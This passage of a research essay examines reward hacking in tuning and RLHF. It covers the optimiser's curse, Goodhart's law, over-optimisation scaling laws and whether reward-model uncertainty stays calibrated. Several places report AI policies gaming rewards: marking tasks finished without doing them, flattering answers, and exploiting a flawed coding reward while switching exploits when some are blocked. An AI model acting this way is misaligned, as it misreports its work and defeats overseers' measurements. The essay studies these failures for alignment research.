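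Some evidence comes from real training. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) used a reward-hacking detector to decide when to stop training Llama2-7B. With GPT-4 as the judge, the resulting model did better on two sets of prompts than both a model trained without early stopping and one trained with a KL penalty. The researchers explain that a KL penalty restricts the policy throughout training, whereas early stopping leaves it free to improve until the detector finds reward hacking.

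Early stopping gives up whatever the policy could still have learned. If an assistant is becoming both better at planning and more flattering, stopping halts both changes. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to keep the useful learning. While a policy trained on clinical counselling or creative writing, a language model periodically read the policy's outputs and wrote penalties for bad habits that the reward model seemed to encourage. A judge model then applied the penalties to every output.

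With the reward model alone, the reward score kept rising but results on outside benchmarks eventually fell. Adding the penalties allowed longer training and gave better final results. These gains remained even after the researchers retrained the reward model on the bad habits they had found. A frozen reward model cannot adapt to new bad habits during training, and the penalties partly make up for this, but only for habits that the language model detects.

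## Does the score still track the intended value once it is searched hard?

How much caution a search needs depends on how its score goes wrong. Write the result of one trial as

J = V(θ) + b(θ) + noise

with V and J in the same units. The noise is the part that changes when someone repeats the trial, for example because training starts from a different random seed. The systematic gap b is the part that comes back every time. If J counts finished tasks and ignores private files, b is high at any setting that teaches the office assistant to pry, and it will be just as high in the tenth trial as in the first.

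Averaging n trials divides the variance of the noise by n but does not change b. A constant b does no harm, because it raises every score equally. But if b differs between settings, the search will favour settings where it is high.

Repeating only part of a trial can make noise look systematic. If every trial uses the same 200 test tasks, a setting that happens to suit those tasks will score well however often the company retrains the assistant. The company would have to test on new tasks to find out that the high score was luck.

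### The optimiser's curse

Suppose 25 settings are equally good, and the company scores each one once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The best score will be about 1.97 too high on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* and warned that the resulting disappointment can be substantial.

*Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes an inflated score from a bad choice. In the example, the company expects too much but loses nothing by its choice, because all 25 settings are equally good. The inflation shrinks when the true values lie further apart, because the best setting then needs less luck to get the top score. Smith and Winkler confirmed this effect in a 2007 correction to their simulations.

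Smith and Winkler's remedy is Bayesian. Suppose the true values of the 25 settings come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has variance 1. Bayes' rule then halves every score:

posterior mean = score × 1 / (1 + 1)

The best score now averages 2.78, and the setting behind it has an average true value of 1.39, exactly as the posterior mean predicts. The bias disappears because the posterior mean is already the average true value given all the scores, and picking a setting based on those scores adds no new information.

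The correction can also change which setting ranks first. If one setting scored 1.5 in a single trial and another averaged 1.2 over four, their posterior means are 0.75 and 0.96, so the second is the better choice.

A Gaussian process makes this correction automatically if its assumptions are right. If the company thought the noise variance was 0.25 when it was really 1, it would predict 2.22 for the winner instead of 1.39. Even a perfect surrogate of J estimates V + b, so it removes the bias from noise but not the bias from b.

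### Checking for luck

The simplest check is to test the top-scoring setting again, with new random seeds and new tasks, and ignore its original score. After a 25-trial search, testing the top three settings four more times each would add 12 trials. Picking the best of those three averages brings back a little selection bias. If the three settings are equally good, the highest average will still be about 0.42 too high.

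To measure how often luck misleads a search, Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, reanalysed public records from seven studies of hyperparameter search. They looked for searches whose final choice did worse on test data than an earlier choice in the same search. Among searches that had found any real improvement, about 60% showed no such loss. In about 10% of them, the final choice was worse than the first setting tried.

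Better measurement reduced the losses. In the study that Schneider and colleagues examined most closely, splitting the data into five parts, testing on each in turn and repeating this five times made the losses about 39% smaller than testing on a single held-out set. Using 5,000 data points instead of 500 made them about a third smaller. Compared with random search, Bayesian optimisation made a loss slightly more likely but about a quarter smaller when it happened. Schneider and colleagues suggest that the surrogate may smooth over noise in the scores.

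Two other precautions look less useful. Reserving separate data for the final choice can make the result worse, because it leaves less data for the search. *Automatic Termination for Hyperparameter Optimization* (2021) proposes ending a search before it overfits the validation score. Schneider and colleagues tested this kind of stopping and found that it reduced the losses only modestly.

Most of these searches tuned small models on tabular data, with validation and test sets drawn from the same source. Held-out data of this kind can show when a good score was due to luck. But a score that counts only finished tasks doesn't measure prying, whether the tasks are old or new.

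### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (2018) develops four versions of it, which Scott Garrabrant had introduced earlier:

- Regressional: choosing the highest score also selects for error. The assistant with the fewest complaints may be a good one, or it may have users who rarely complain.
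- Extremal: a relationship that holds in the ordinary range breaks down at the extremes. Fewer interruptions usually please users, until the assistant buys the wrong flight without asking.
- Causal: the measure goes along with value but doesn't produce it. If satisfied users write longer messages and the company rewards long messages, the assistant may learn to ask for details it doesn't need.
- Adversarial: someone with other aims exploits the measure. If the company counts confirmed bookings, an airline could show a confirmation page for a place on a waiting list.

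The regressional version has a simple formula. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, consider a normally distributed value and an independent, normally distributed error. The share of any gain in the score that is real is then

Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(error))

If V and b vary equally across settings, half of the gain is real. The calculation is the same as before for the 25 settings, with b in place of the noise, so the best setting scores 2.78 and is worth 1.39. The company can't find this out by repeating trials, because the spread between repeats shows only the variance of the noise, and J contains no information that would let the company estimate the variance of b.

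Under these assumptions, more searching would still raise V, but by less than the score suggests. V would fall only if the errors were worse than assumed. Eliezer Yudkowsky combined the optimiser's curse with Goodhart's law under the name *Goodhart's Curse*, the idea that optimising a proxy selects for points where the proxy most exceeds the value. Suppose J is exactly right at 95 settings out of 100 and 2 points too high at the other five. A spot check of ten random settings would miss all five more than half the time, but a thorough search would probably end at one of them.

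### Leaving out something people value

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) works out when an incomplete objective does unlimited damage. In its example, a recommendation system affects advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The system's value is the sum of the four, and limited attention keeps the sum of their squares at or below 100. The system's objective includes only advertising revenue and quality of engagement.

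Suppose the system starts with revenue and engagement at 1 and diversity and well-being at 7, for a total value of 16. As it shifts towards revenue and engagement, the objective rises from 2 to 10 and the total value rises to 20, when all four stand at 5. After that, the objective keeps rising but the total value falls. When the objective reaches its maximum of 14.1, revenue and engagement are at 7.07, diversity and well-being are at zero, and the total value is also 14.1, which is lower than at the start.

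The loss stops there only because this version of the example doesn't let anything fall below zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that an incomplete objective eventually drives value below any level one cares to name, if the following conditions hold:

- People always prefer more of each attribute, and more of any attribute uses up a shared resource.
- No attribute can rise or fall without limit while the state of the world stays both feasible and acceptable.
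- At least one omitted attribute can fall far enough.
- The system optimises its objective all the way.

The last condition matters a lot for a short search. A company that stopped when the objective reached 10 would have had the best possible outcome, but it could not have known from the objective when to stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that value keeps rising if people regularly update the objective to include whatever matters most at the margin, provided the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the updates. For reward tuning, this suggests reviewing J after every batch of trials instead of fixing it for all 50, and adding, say, a count of complaints as soon as complaints appear.

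### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows that a KL penalty meant to limit how far a policy can exploit a reward model can fail completely when the model's errors have a heavy tail. A tail is heavy if the probability of an error exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential in x.

Suppose that, under the starting policy, rewards exceed x with probability 1/x³ for every x above 1. Outputs with rewards above 1,000 have a total probability of one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% increases the average reward by about 15, with a KL divergence of 0.15 from the starting policy. A policy that instead gives a probability of 1 in 100,000 to outputs with rewards above a million also increases the average reward by about 15, but its KL divergence is only 0.0003. This second policy behaves almost exactly like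 the starting policy, so its average V is almost unchanged unless V also has a heavy tail.

The theorem assumes a heavy-tailed reward and a light-tailed V, but it doesn't require the error to be independent of V. It proves only that such policies exist, not that training finds them. Kwa and colleagues also prove, more reassuringly, that if the error is light-tailed and independent of V, and V has no upper limit, then weakening the penalty raises V without limit.

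Tests for heavy tails in the rewards of two open reward models found mostly light tails. One of the models, Starling 7B-alpha, was also searched directly for inputs that would get extreme rewards. A policy that 1% of the time used the best input found would have a KL divergence above 13 and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main weakness of reward models like these, although the search could not cover every possible input.

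Dependence between the error and V seems a more likely cause. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores very good and very bad answers (V above 1 or below −1) exactly but makes errors with a standard deviation of 2 on ordinary ones. These errors average zero at every level of quality and have light tails. Yet an extremely high reward almost certainly belongs to an ordinary answer that the model overrated, so selecting for such rewards yields a V of about 1 at most.

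A bounded score, such as accuracy, can't have a heavy tail. But imposing a bound can discard information that matters. If a company sets a minimum on a trading system's reward, the system has no incentive to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one when both receive that minimum.

### What experiments have measured

Gao and colleagues ran the first large experiment on over-optimisation in 2022, with models from the GPT-3 generation. Human judgements cost too much, so a reward model with 6 billion parameters, the "gold" model, took the place of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and the researchers trained smaller proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its labels. They then optimised against each proxy and tracked the gold score. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the following curves fitted the gain in gold score:

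- Best-of-n selection: d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α describes the early gain and β the later decline. For example, with α = 1 and β = 0.25, the best-of-n curve peaks at d = 2 and returns to zero at d = 4. Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, which for best-of-n is log n − (n − 1)/n, so the peak comes at about n = 147 and the return to zero at about n = 24 million.

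Larger proxies and more comparisons gave better gold scores, though proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as early stopping. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) later found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

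Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one:

best possible gain ∝ √min(log M, K)

Once the policy's KL divergence budget exceeds roughly log M, where M is the number of comparisons behind the proxy, moving the policy further gains nothing because the comparisons contain no more information to exploit. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 would raise the best possible gain by only about 40%.

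The test of the rule used a gold model with 70 billion parameters, proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-N selection with N up to 8,192. For the smallest proxy, a curve in √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, a curve in log M explained 99.0%, and a straight line in M explained 57%. The data for that proxy therefore show that the growth is slow, but they hardly distinguish between √log M and log M. The advantage of √log M was clearer for the larger proxies.

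The theory also connects over-optimisation to the optimiser's curse. It treats the true rewards of different answers as independent draws from a normal distribution. If the proxy is the correct posterior mean of those rewards, its predictions are right on average even for the answers it selects, so the true reward levels off and never falls. In that model, a falling gold score is a sign that the proxy is not the correct posterior mean.

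Aouad and colleagues selected among finished answers and trained no policies. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained policies on creative writing. In each round, a judge model compared two stories by the current policy, which was then trained towards the winner. Some judges reasoned before giving a verdict and others answered immediately. The gold model had 32 billion parameters and was trained on readers' votes on Reddit stories.

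On a fixed set of human stories, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the immediate judges did at every size. But the immediate judges produced policies with higher peak gold ratings in seven of eight matched comparisons. Policies trained by reasoning judges also fell further from their peaks, by an average of 130 Elo points, compared with 60 for those trained by immediate judges. A 130-point drop means that the gold model would prefer the peak version to the final one about 68% of the time. One reasoning judge produced a better policy at 79.2% accuracy than it did after further training raised its accuracy to 82.3%. Raychev and colleagues trained the two kinds of judge by different methods, so reasoning itself may not be the cause. Still, choosing a judge by its accuracy on a fixed test would often have meant choosing the worse one.

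The effect of policy size is less settled. Gao and colleagues found that policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters over-optimised by about the same amount. Raychev and colleagues, using a reasoning judge, found that the gold rating peaked around step 130 for their largest policy (8 billion parameters) and around step 320 for a 4-billion-parameter policy. Their two smaller policies were still near their peaks when the runs ended at about step 460.

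Stronger optimisation sometimes raised the gold rating. With an immediate judge, weakening the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, from 0.1 to 0.002, raised the peak rating from 357 to 1,122. Those policies apparently had not reached the point where further change does harm.

The gold model in all of these experiments is itself a proxy. In one of Raychev and colleagues' settings, 94% of the stories from the immediate judge's policy began with the same line at the point where the gold model rated that policy highest, and few readers would want that. When a different model compared the two kinds of policy, it preferred the immediate judge's about half the time (42 of 80 cases). The curves therefore show how one learned model diverges from another, and the divergence from people's judgement could be larger.

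### Does a small search exert less pressure?

These curves may hardly apply to tuning a few reward weights, because that search picks one setting out of 25 or 50, while reinforcement learning makes thousands of updates to billions of parameters. If the company draws 25 settings at random and keeps the best, the limit for best-of-25 selection applies, so a defect that occurs in one setting in 10,000 would reach the final choice in at most one search in 400. Bayesian optimisation loosens this limit because it places later trials near earlier high scores, including scores that were high because of b.

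A more serious weakness in the argument is that each trial trains a whole policy, and that training can apply all the optimisation pressure that the outer search lacks. Suppose that at 5% of settings, the assistant learns to mark tasks as finished without doing them, and that this gives the highest J. With 25 random settings, there is a 72% chance that at least one trial produces this behaviour, in which case the search will choose such a setting.

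Whether J still tracks the intended value depends heavily on where J comes from. If the reward model that trains the policies also scores the trials, as in the study that spread a reward over the words of an answer, every training update can push the policy towards the errors in J. If J is instead the number of users who keep the assistant for a month, and the training reward includes nothing derived from that number, training cannot directly exploit the errors in J, and only the choice among 25 settings selects for them. Most real cases fall in between, because the training reward and J both count finished tasks.

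More capable policies may make the inner pressure worse. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026) reports that larger models trained on a flawed coding reward began to reason explicitly about the reward and how to satisfy it. When the researchers blocked the known exploits, the models switched to the remaining ones. A search that raises the penalty on one kind of cheating may likewise end with a policy that cheats in a way neither the penalty nor J measures. Searching over few parameters doesn't prevent failure either, as the simulated robot arm in Fetch-Reach got worse during a search over two.

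In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that capability matters more than the form of the search. They study an agent that understands its environment and perfectly maximises a fixed reward based on outcomes, in a world where random behaviour is harmless but optimising an arbitrary goal is disastrous. Under their conditions, a safe reward would have to contain an impractically large amount of information about what people want. Setting ten weights to three digits each can add at most about 100 bits. Marklund and colleagues also prove that limiting the agent's capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces valuable results. No current policy maximises its reward perfectly, so the theorem doesn't show how close today's systems are to this danger. It is still a reason for a company to watch how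 strongly each trial optimises, as well as how many trials it runs.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of these experiments measured V while searching over the reward parameters of trained policies. A direct test would train policies on a task with about ten reward weights, using 100 settings of those weights, two model sizes and three random seeds, for 600 runs in total. At 288 GPU-hours per run, this would take about 173,000 GPU-hours, less than half of what Khatri and colleagues used for their study of training methods.

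The researchers would score every policy with the reward model that trained it and with an outcome not used in training. People who had used each assistant would then judge it without knowing its settings, which would give the best available measure of V. The researchers would estimate the noise from differences between seeds, and b at each setting from the remaining gap between the average J and people's judgement.

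With this table of results, the researchers could replay thousands of searches without further training. They could compare random search with Bayesian optimisation at 5, 10, 25 and 50 trials, and plot both J and V for the setting each search chose. A pilot could save resources by using a task where V is known exactly. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) includes one built from multiple-choice questions with hints, where the proxy rewards the hinted answer and the true reward goes to the correct one.

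If V kept rising with the number of trials under both scores, the case for tuning against a measured outcome would be much stronger. If V fell only when J came from the reward model used in training, companies could keep searching but would need an independent score. If V fell under both scores, and sooner for the larger policies, a small number of reward parameters would offer little protection, and companies would have to limit the training within each trial.

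## Is the model's uncertainty right where the search goes?

All four views rely on a posterior to choose the next test, to describe which rewards fit the evidence, or to decide how cautious to be. But a search tends to move towards regions with little data, either because σ is large there or because the estimate is too high and no test has corrected it yet. The uncertainty therefore has to be accurate in the regions with the least evidence to check it against.

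### Calibration before and after selection

A model is calibrated if its probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. When it gives an answer a 70% chance of being preferred, people should prefer that answer 70% of the time, and its 90% intervals should contain the true value 90% of the time. The usual measure, expected calibration error, groups predictions by their probability, finds the gap between predicted probability and observed frequency in each group, and averages the gaps.

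A reward model can be well calibrated on average, just as it can be accurate on average, and still be wrong about the answers a search selects. For example, its 90% intervals might contain the true value for 900 of 950 familiar answers but for none of 50 unfamiliar answers that it overrates. Overall coverage would be exactly 90%, but a policy that maximises the score would mostly choose among those 50.

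Intervals that are calibrated for settings picked in advance can be miscalibrated for the setting a search selects. Suppose 25 equally good settings are each scored once, with noise of standard deviation 1. The interval "score ± 1.64" contains the true value 90% of the time for any setting picked in advance, but the true value of the highest-scoring setting lies below its interval 72% of the time. This is the optimiser's curse again. A posterior avoids it only if its probabilities are correct given all the scores.

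Afrin and Shihab (2026) state the requirement formally in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. They bound how far a search can overstate quality. When the search reacts to earlier scores, the bound applies only if the limits on the judges' errors still hold given everything the search has seen. They warn that this condition can fail when a policy trains against its judges.

Existing tests mostly measure average calibration. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty on human-preference benchmarks. In the two model sizes examined most closely, the calibration error was below 0.1 for predicted probabilities and below 0.01 for upper and lower bounds. No method was consistently best, and starting from a network already tuned as a reward model often mattered more than the choice of method. But the test pairs came from a fixed benchmark, and no search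 had selected the answers. The researchers left out reinforcement learning to study the estimates in isolation.

### A wrong noise level

The posterior mean protects a search from lucky scores only if the assumed noise level is right. Suppose a setting's true value has a normal prior with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and one trial scores 3. By Bayes' rule, the posterior mean is the score divided by 1 + s², where s is the standard deviation of the noise. If the company assumes s is 0.5 when it is really 1, its estimate is 3/1.25 = 2.4 instead of 3/2 = 1.5.

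The uncertainty is wrong as well. The company would calculate a standard deviation of 0.45 and might use 1.5, two standard deviations below its estimate, as a cautious lower bound. The true value would fall below that bound about half the time, instead of about 2% of the time.

The error in the estimate is 0.3 times the score, so it is positive for high scores, negative for low ones and zero on average. A check over all settings would show no bias, but a search for high scores would select settings whose scores are overestimated. A company can easily make this mistake if it tests every repeat on the same tasks, because the spread between repeats then understates the noise.

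### A wrong length scale

In the office assistant example, the surrogate had a length scale of 0.3. After two trials, it gave w = 0.4 a mean of 0.28 and a standard deviation of 0.52. If the right length scale were 0.1, the trial at w = 0.2 would provide little information about w = 0.4, and the correct mean and standard deviation would be 0.07 and 0.99. The surrogate's 90% interval would then miss the true average score 40% of the time.

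If the length scale is too short, the surrogate stays uncertain about settings whose values it could have inferred from earlier trials, and the search wastes trials on them. This happened in BO-IRL when standard kernels treated equivalent rewards as unrelated.

Both mistakes are easy to check for in Bayesian optimisation, because the search chooses the setting for every trial after the first few. Before each trial, the company can record the surrogate's 90% interval for the score, with noise included, and then count how often the score falls outside it. If the intervals are right, the company should expect two misses in 20 trials, and would see five or more only about 4% of the time. This check compares predictions with J, so it can't detect a gap between J and V.

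### A possibility nobody included

Because Bayes' rule multiplies prior probabilities, a possibility that starts at zero stays at zero whatever the data.

Suppose the company assumes that either 10% or 30% of users object when the assistant opens a private file, with equal probability, but the real figure is 60%. If 12 of the first 20 users object, the posterior probability of the 30% figure rises above 99.99%, because the posterior covers only the two figures in the prior and 30% fits the responses much better than 10%. Checking the 30% figure directly against the responses would show that something is wrong, because if it were right, 12 or more of 20 users would object in only about one sample in 200.

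The company could reserve 1% of the prior for "some other rate", spread evenly between 0 and 100%. That 1% would grow to 20% after 20 users, and to 89% after 40 users with 24 objections. But this works only because somebody counted objections. If nobody records which files the assistant opens, the company has no data that could support the missing explanation.

### Errors that annotators share

Models of human feedback usually treat annotators' errors as independent, so that more answers steadily reduce the uncertainty. But many annotators may overrate the same thing, such as a confident tone. If the errors of n equally reliable annotators have an average correlation of ρ, the number of independent annotators who would give an equally accurate average is

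n_effective = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Afrin and Shihab apply this formula from survey statistics to AI judges, but it also holds for people. With a correlation of 0.1, 100 annotators give about as much information as nine independent ones. A model that assumes independence would give a standard deviation less than a third of the correct value. Hiring more annotators would hardly help, because the effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is ten here.

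Disagreement between judges doesn't reveal an error they all share. If five judges all give a flattering answer 8 out of 10, the answer may deserve 8, or it may deserve 5 and all five may have overrated it by 3. Afrin and Shihab prove in general that nobody can identify a shared error from the judges' scores without an outside measure of quality or further assumptions.

### Ensembles

The most common way to estimate a large reward model's uncertainty is to train several models on the same comparisons with different random seeds. The average of their scores serves as the reward and the spread as σ. Comparisons don't fix the zero point of a reward, so two models could agree about every pair of answers and still differ by 5 on every score, which would inflate σ. Designers therefore add a training term that pulls each model's scores towards zero.

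In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of people to compare an ensemble's average score with two cautious rules: the lowest score, and the average minus a penalty for disagreement. In best-of-n selection, with up to 12,500 answers per prompt, they saw no over-optimisation under either cautious rule, but the plain average did over-optimise when 25% of the training labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation, but eliminating it also required a small KL penalty.

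Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?*, which used reward models trained on human labels. For each task and model size, they built 25 reward models by fine-tuning each of five pretrained models five separate times. Models of the same size had nearly the same accuracy on familiar data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 answers was best.

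This variety made ensembles useful. On a summarisation task, when a single model selected the summary, a larger reward model scored it higher than the starting policy's summary 85.3% of the time. This rose to 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining run and 90% with five from separate runs.

But reinforcement learning also exploited errors the ensemble members shared. In the human comparisons, about 8% of assistant answers were lists, among preferred and rejected answers alike. After training against the ensemble, about half were lists. Summaries doubled in length when the reward was for quality. They became shorter and lost their numbers when the reward was for factual accuracy. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles measure uncertainty well in borderline cases, but far from the training data all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

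Later work explains why a bigger ensemble doesn't solve this. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz et al., 2026) proves that as an ensemble of n members grows, the value of the policy trained on its average reward approaches that of a policy trained on the members' expected reward, and the gap shrinks like 1/√n. This limit is the best policy available under the same KL penalty if the members' errors average out to zero, but any bias they share carries over to the policy. For example, suppose each member's error is the sum of a shared part with a standard deviation of 0.5 and an independent part with a standard deviation of 1. The standard deviation of the average's error is then 0.67 with five members and 0.51 with 100, and it never falls below 0.5.

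Afrin and Shihab estimated that four AI judges were worth only about 1.5 independent ones. The true figure may be higher, because they measured quality with another learned judge, whose errors look like errors that the four share. For equally reliable judges, their bound on overstatement grows like √(log K / n_effective) when a search picks from K answers. Raising the effective number of judges from 1 to 1.5 lowers the bound by 18%, but searching 1,024 answers instead of 32 raises it by 41%, so a larger search can easily cancel the benefit of a panel.

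### Laplace estimates over low-rank adapters

Ensembles take a lot of time and memory because every member is a large network. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) gives the members one shared network with separate output layers, and reports the same protection as a full ensemble with less time and memory. *Bayesian Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (Yang, Robeyns and colleagues, 2024) cites less favourable results for ensembles of output layers, and estimates uncertainty from a single reward model instead.

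The reward model of Yang and colleagues uses low-rank adapters, which keep the original weights fixed and add a small trainable correction, the product of two thin matrices, to each weight matrix. For a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix and a rank of 8, training adjusts 16,000 numbers instead of a million. Yang and colleagues apply the Laplace approximation to these adapter weights, whereas Cercola and colleagues applied it only to the last layer. The formula for the variance of an answer's reward has the same form, but it uses how much the reward changes with each adapter weight in place of the last layer's features. An answer's final score is its reward minus a multiple of this variance or of its square root.

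In the test, a gold model with 7 billion parameters labelled the training pairs for a proxy with 70 million. The proxy then chose among up to 12,500 answers to each of 1,000 prompts. With the ordinary proxy, the gold score eventually fell as the number of answers grew. Both penalties improved the gold score considerably and worked about equally well. An ensemble did much better than the single proxy, and an ensemble with Laplace penalties did better still. The researchers present these results as curves, without summary numbers. Their conclusion extends the claim to reinforcement learning, but the results section covers only best-of-n.

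The penalty grew as the search got stronger, as it should if σ is useful. However, the test shows only that subtracting the penalty helped, not how often the gold score fell inside the model's intervals.

### The Bayesian non-negative reward model

Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, redesign the reward model itself. They describe each answer by 1,024 factors, such as refusing a request or giving instructions step by step, and calculate

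r = a₁c₁ + a₂c₂ + …

where a is how strongly the answer activates a factor and c is that factor's weight, which is the same for all answers. None of these numbers can be negative, and the model learns a distribution for each instead of a single value. A prior pushes most of them towards zero. The hope is that misleading features, such as length, end up with almost no weight.

With 40,000 training comparisons and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, the new reward model raised accuracy on unseen comparisons from 68.8% to 74.2%. It also reduced the correlation between length and reward from 0.49 to 0.12 on a test set in which the worse answers are deliberately longer. In best-of-N selection with up to 405 answers, the gold score eventually fell with an ordinary reward model but not with the new one.

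The evidence from reinforcement learning is weaker than it first appears. Duan and colleagues trained two policies and tested them on eight benchmarks. The averages they report for the starting models don't match the individual results, so the table uses averages recalculated from those results.

| Policy | Before training | After training | Gain | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.1-8B-Instruct | 67.5 | 75.0 | 7.5 | 12.2 |
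| OpenRLHF-Llama3-8B-SFT | 62.1 | 62.3 | 0.2 | 6.6 |

About two-thirds of the first policy's gain comes from a single quiz benchmark, where accuracy rose from 33% to 72%. For the second policy, four of the five rival reward models gave a higher average. Two human experts compared 50 pairs of answers from the first policy and its starting model. On average, they preferred the first policy in 51% of pairs and the starting model in 31%. These preferences suggest that the training helped, but they don't compare the new reward model with an ordinary one.

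None of these tests measures whether the model's uncertainty is right, and the gains could come entirely from discarding misleading features. The training method also gives little reason to expect the uncertainty to be calibrated. The standard formula gives the prior on each answer's factors a weight of 1, but Duan and colleagues use 0.00001 because it gave the best accuracy.

### Is rough uncertainty better than none?

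Defenders of these methods can reply that an uncertainty estimate can be useful without being calibrated. In the noise example, the posterior mean of 2.4 was too high, but it was closer to the correct 1.5 than the raw score of 3. A cautious rule mainly needs σ to be larger where the errors are larger. If σ is always half the right size, doubling κ corrects it.

There is some evidence for this reply. Afrin and Shihab tested every possible panel of five AI judges on school maths problems with known answers. A small model wrote 32 answers to each problem and the panel picked one. The panel of five picked a correct answer 2.8 percentage points more often than single judges (95% interval 0.3 to 5.8), and it overstated quality less. But the panel, using its average score, still picked a correct answer for only 10% of the test problems, although 37% had one among the 32.

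These results support averaging more than they support σ. None of the more elaborate rules, including a penalty for disagreement, clearly picked more correct answers than the plain average. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the plain average usually did about as well as anything else. The penalty did help in Coste and colleagues' test with noisy labels and in Yang and colleagues' test of a single model. However, in 2022 Adam Gleave and Geoffrey Irving found that an ensemble's uncertainty was only weakly related to its error, and that using that uncertainty to choose comparisons was no better than choosing at random.

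A rough uncertainty estimate can also make a choice worse. Suppose an honest but unusual answer has an average score of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.5, while a flattering answer averages 0.9 with a standard deviation of only 0.1 because every ensemble member overrates flattery in the same way. Ranking by average score favours the honest answer. Subtracting one standard deviation lowers the scores to 0.5 and 0.8, so the cautious rule favours the flattering one.

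### Measuring calibration where the search ends

A direct test would check calibration against new human judgements of the outputs that a search selects. Researchers would freeze a reward model and its uncertainty estimate, then use them to pick the best of 1, 16, 256 and 4,096 answers. For each selected answer, they would record the predicted probability that a person prefers it to a reference answer. New judges would then compare the two answers without knowing which one the search had picked.

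Comparing predicted and observed preferences at each strength of search would show whether the model stays calibrated on what the search selects. If the average prediction were 80%, 400 independent judgements would measure the true rate to within about 4 points. Testing three kinds of uncertainty estimate at four strengths would take 4,800 judgements, or 80 hours at a minute each. A guarantee about individual selections would need far more data. Afrin and Shihab tried to calculate one from 80 pairs of answers and found it too loose to be informative. They estimate that a precise one would take about 100,000 pairs.

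Some judges should have time to check facts and access to records, such as a log of the files an assistant opened. If the judges work under the same conditions as the people who labelled the training data, and both groups read quickly and overrate confident answers, the predictions will match the judgements and the shared error will stay hidden. Other AI models are a poor substitute for human judges. Afrin and Shihab compared two judge models from different families and found that the models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.42 on maths problems and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

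Each trained assistant provides only one prediction to check in a search over reward parameters, so researchers would have to pool many searches. They could replay searches on the 100 settings in the experiment proposed earlier, using people's judgements as J, and compare the surrogate's intervals with those judgements at every setting the searches picked. They should also check whether σ rises with the size of the error. If it does, a company can correct an overconfident surrogate by raising κ, but if σ is smallest where the errors are largest, raising κ will make the choices worse.
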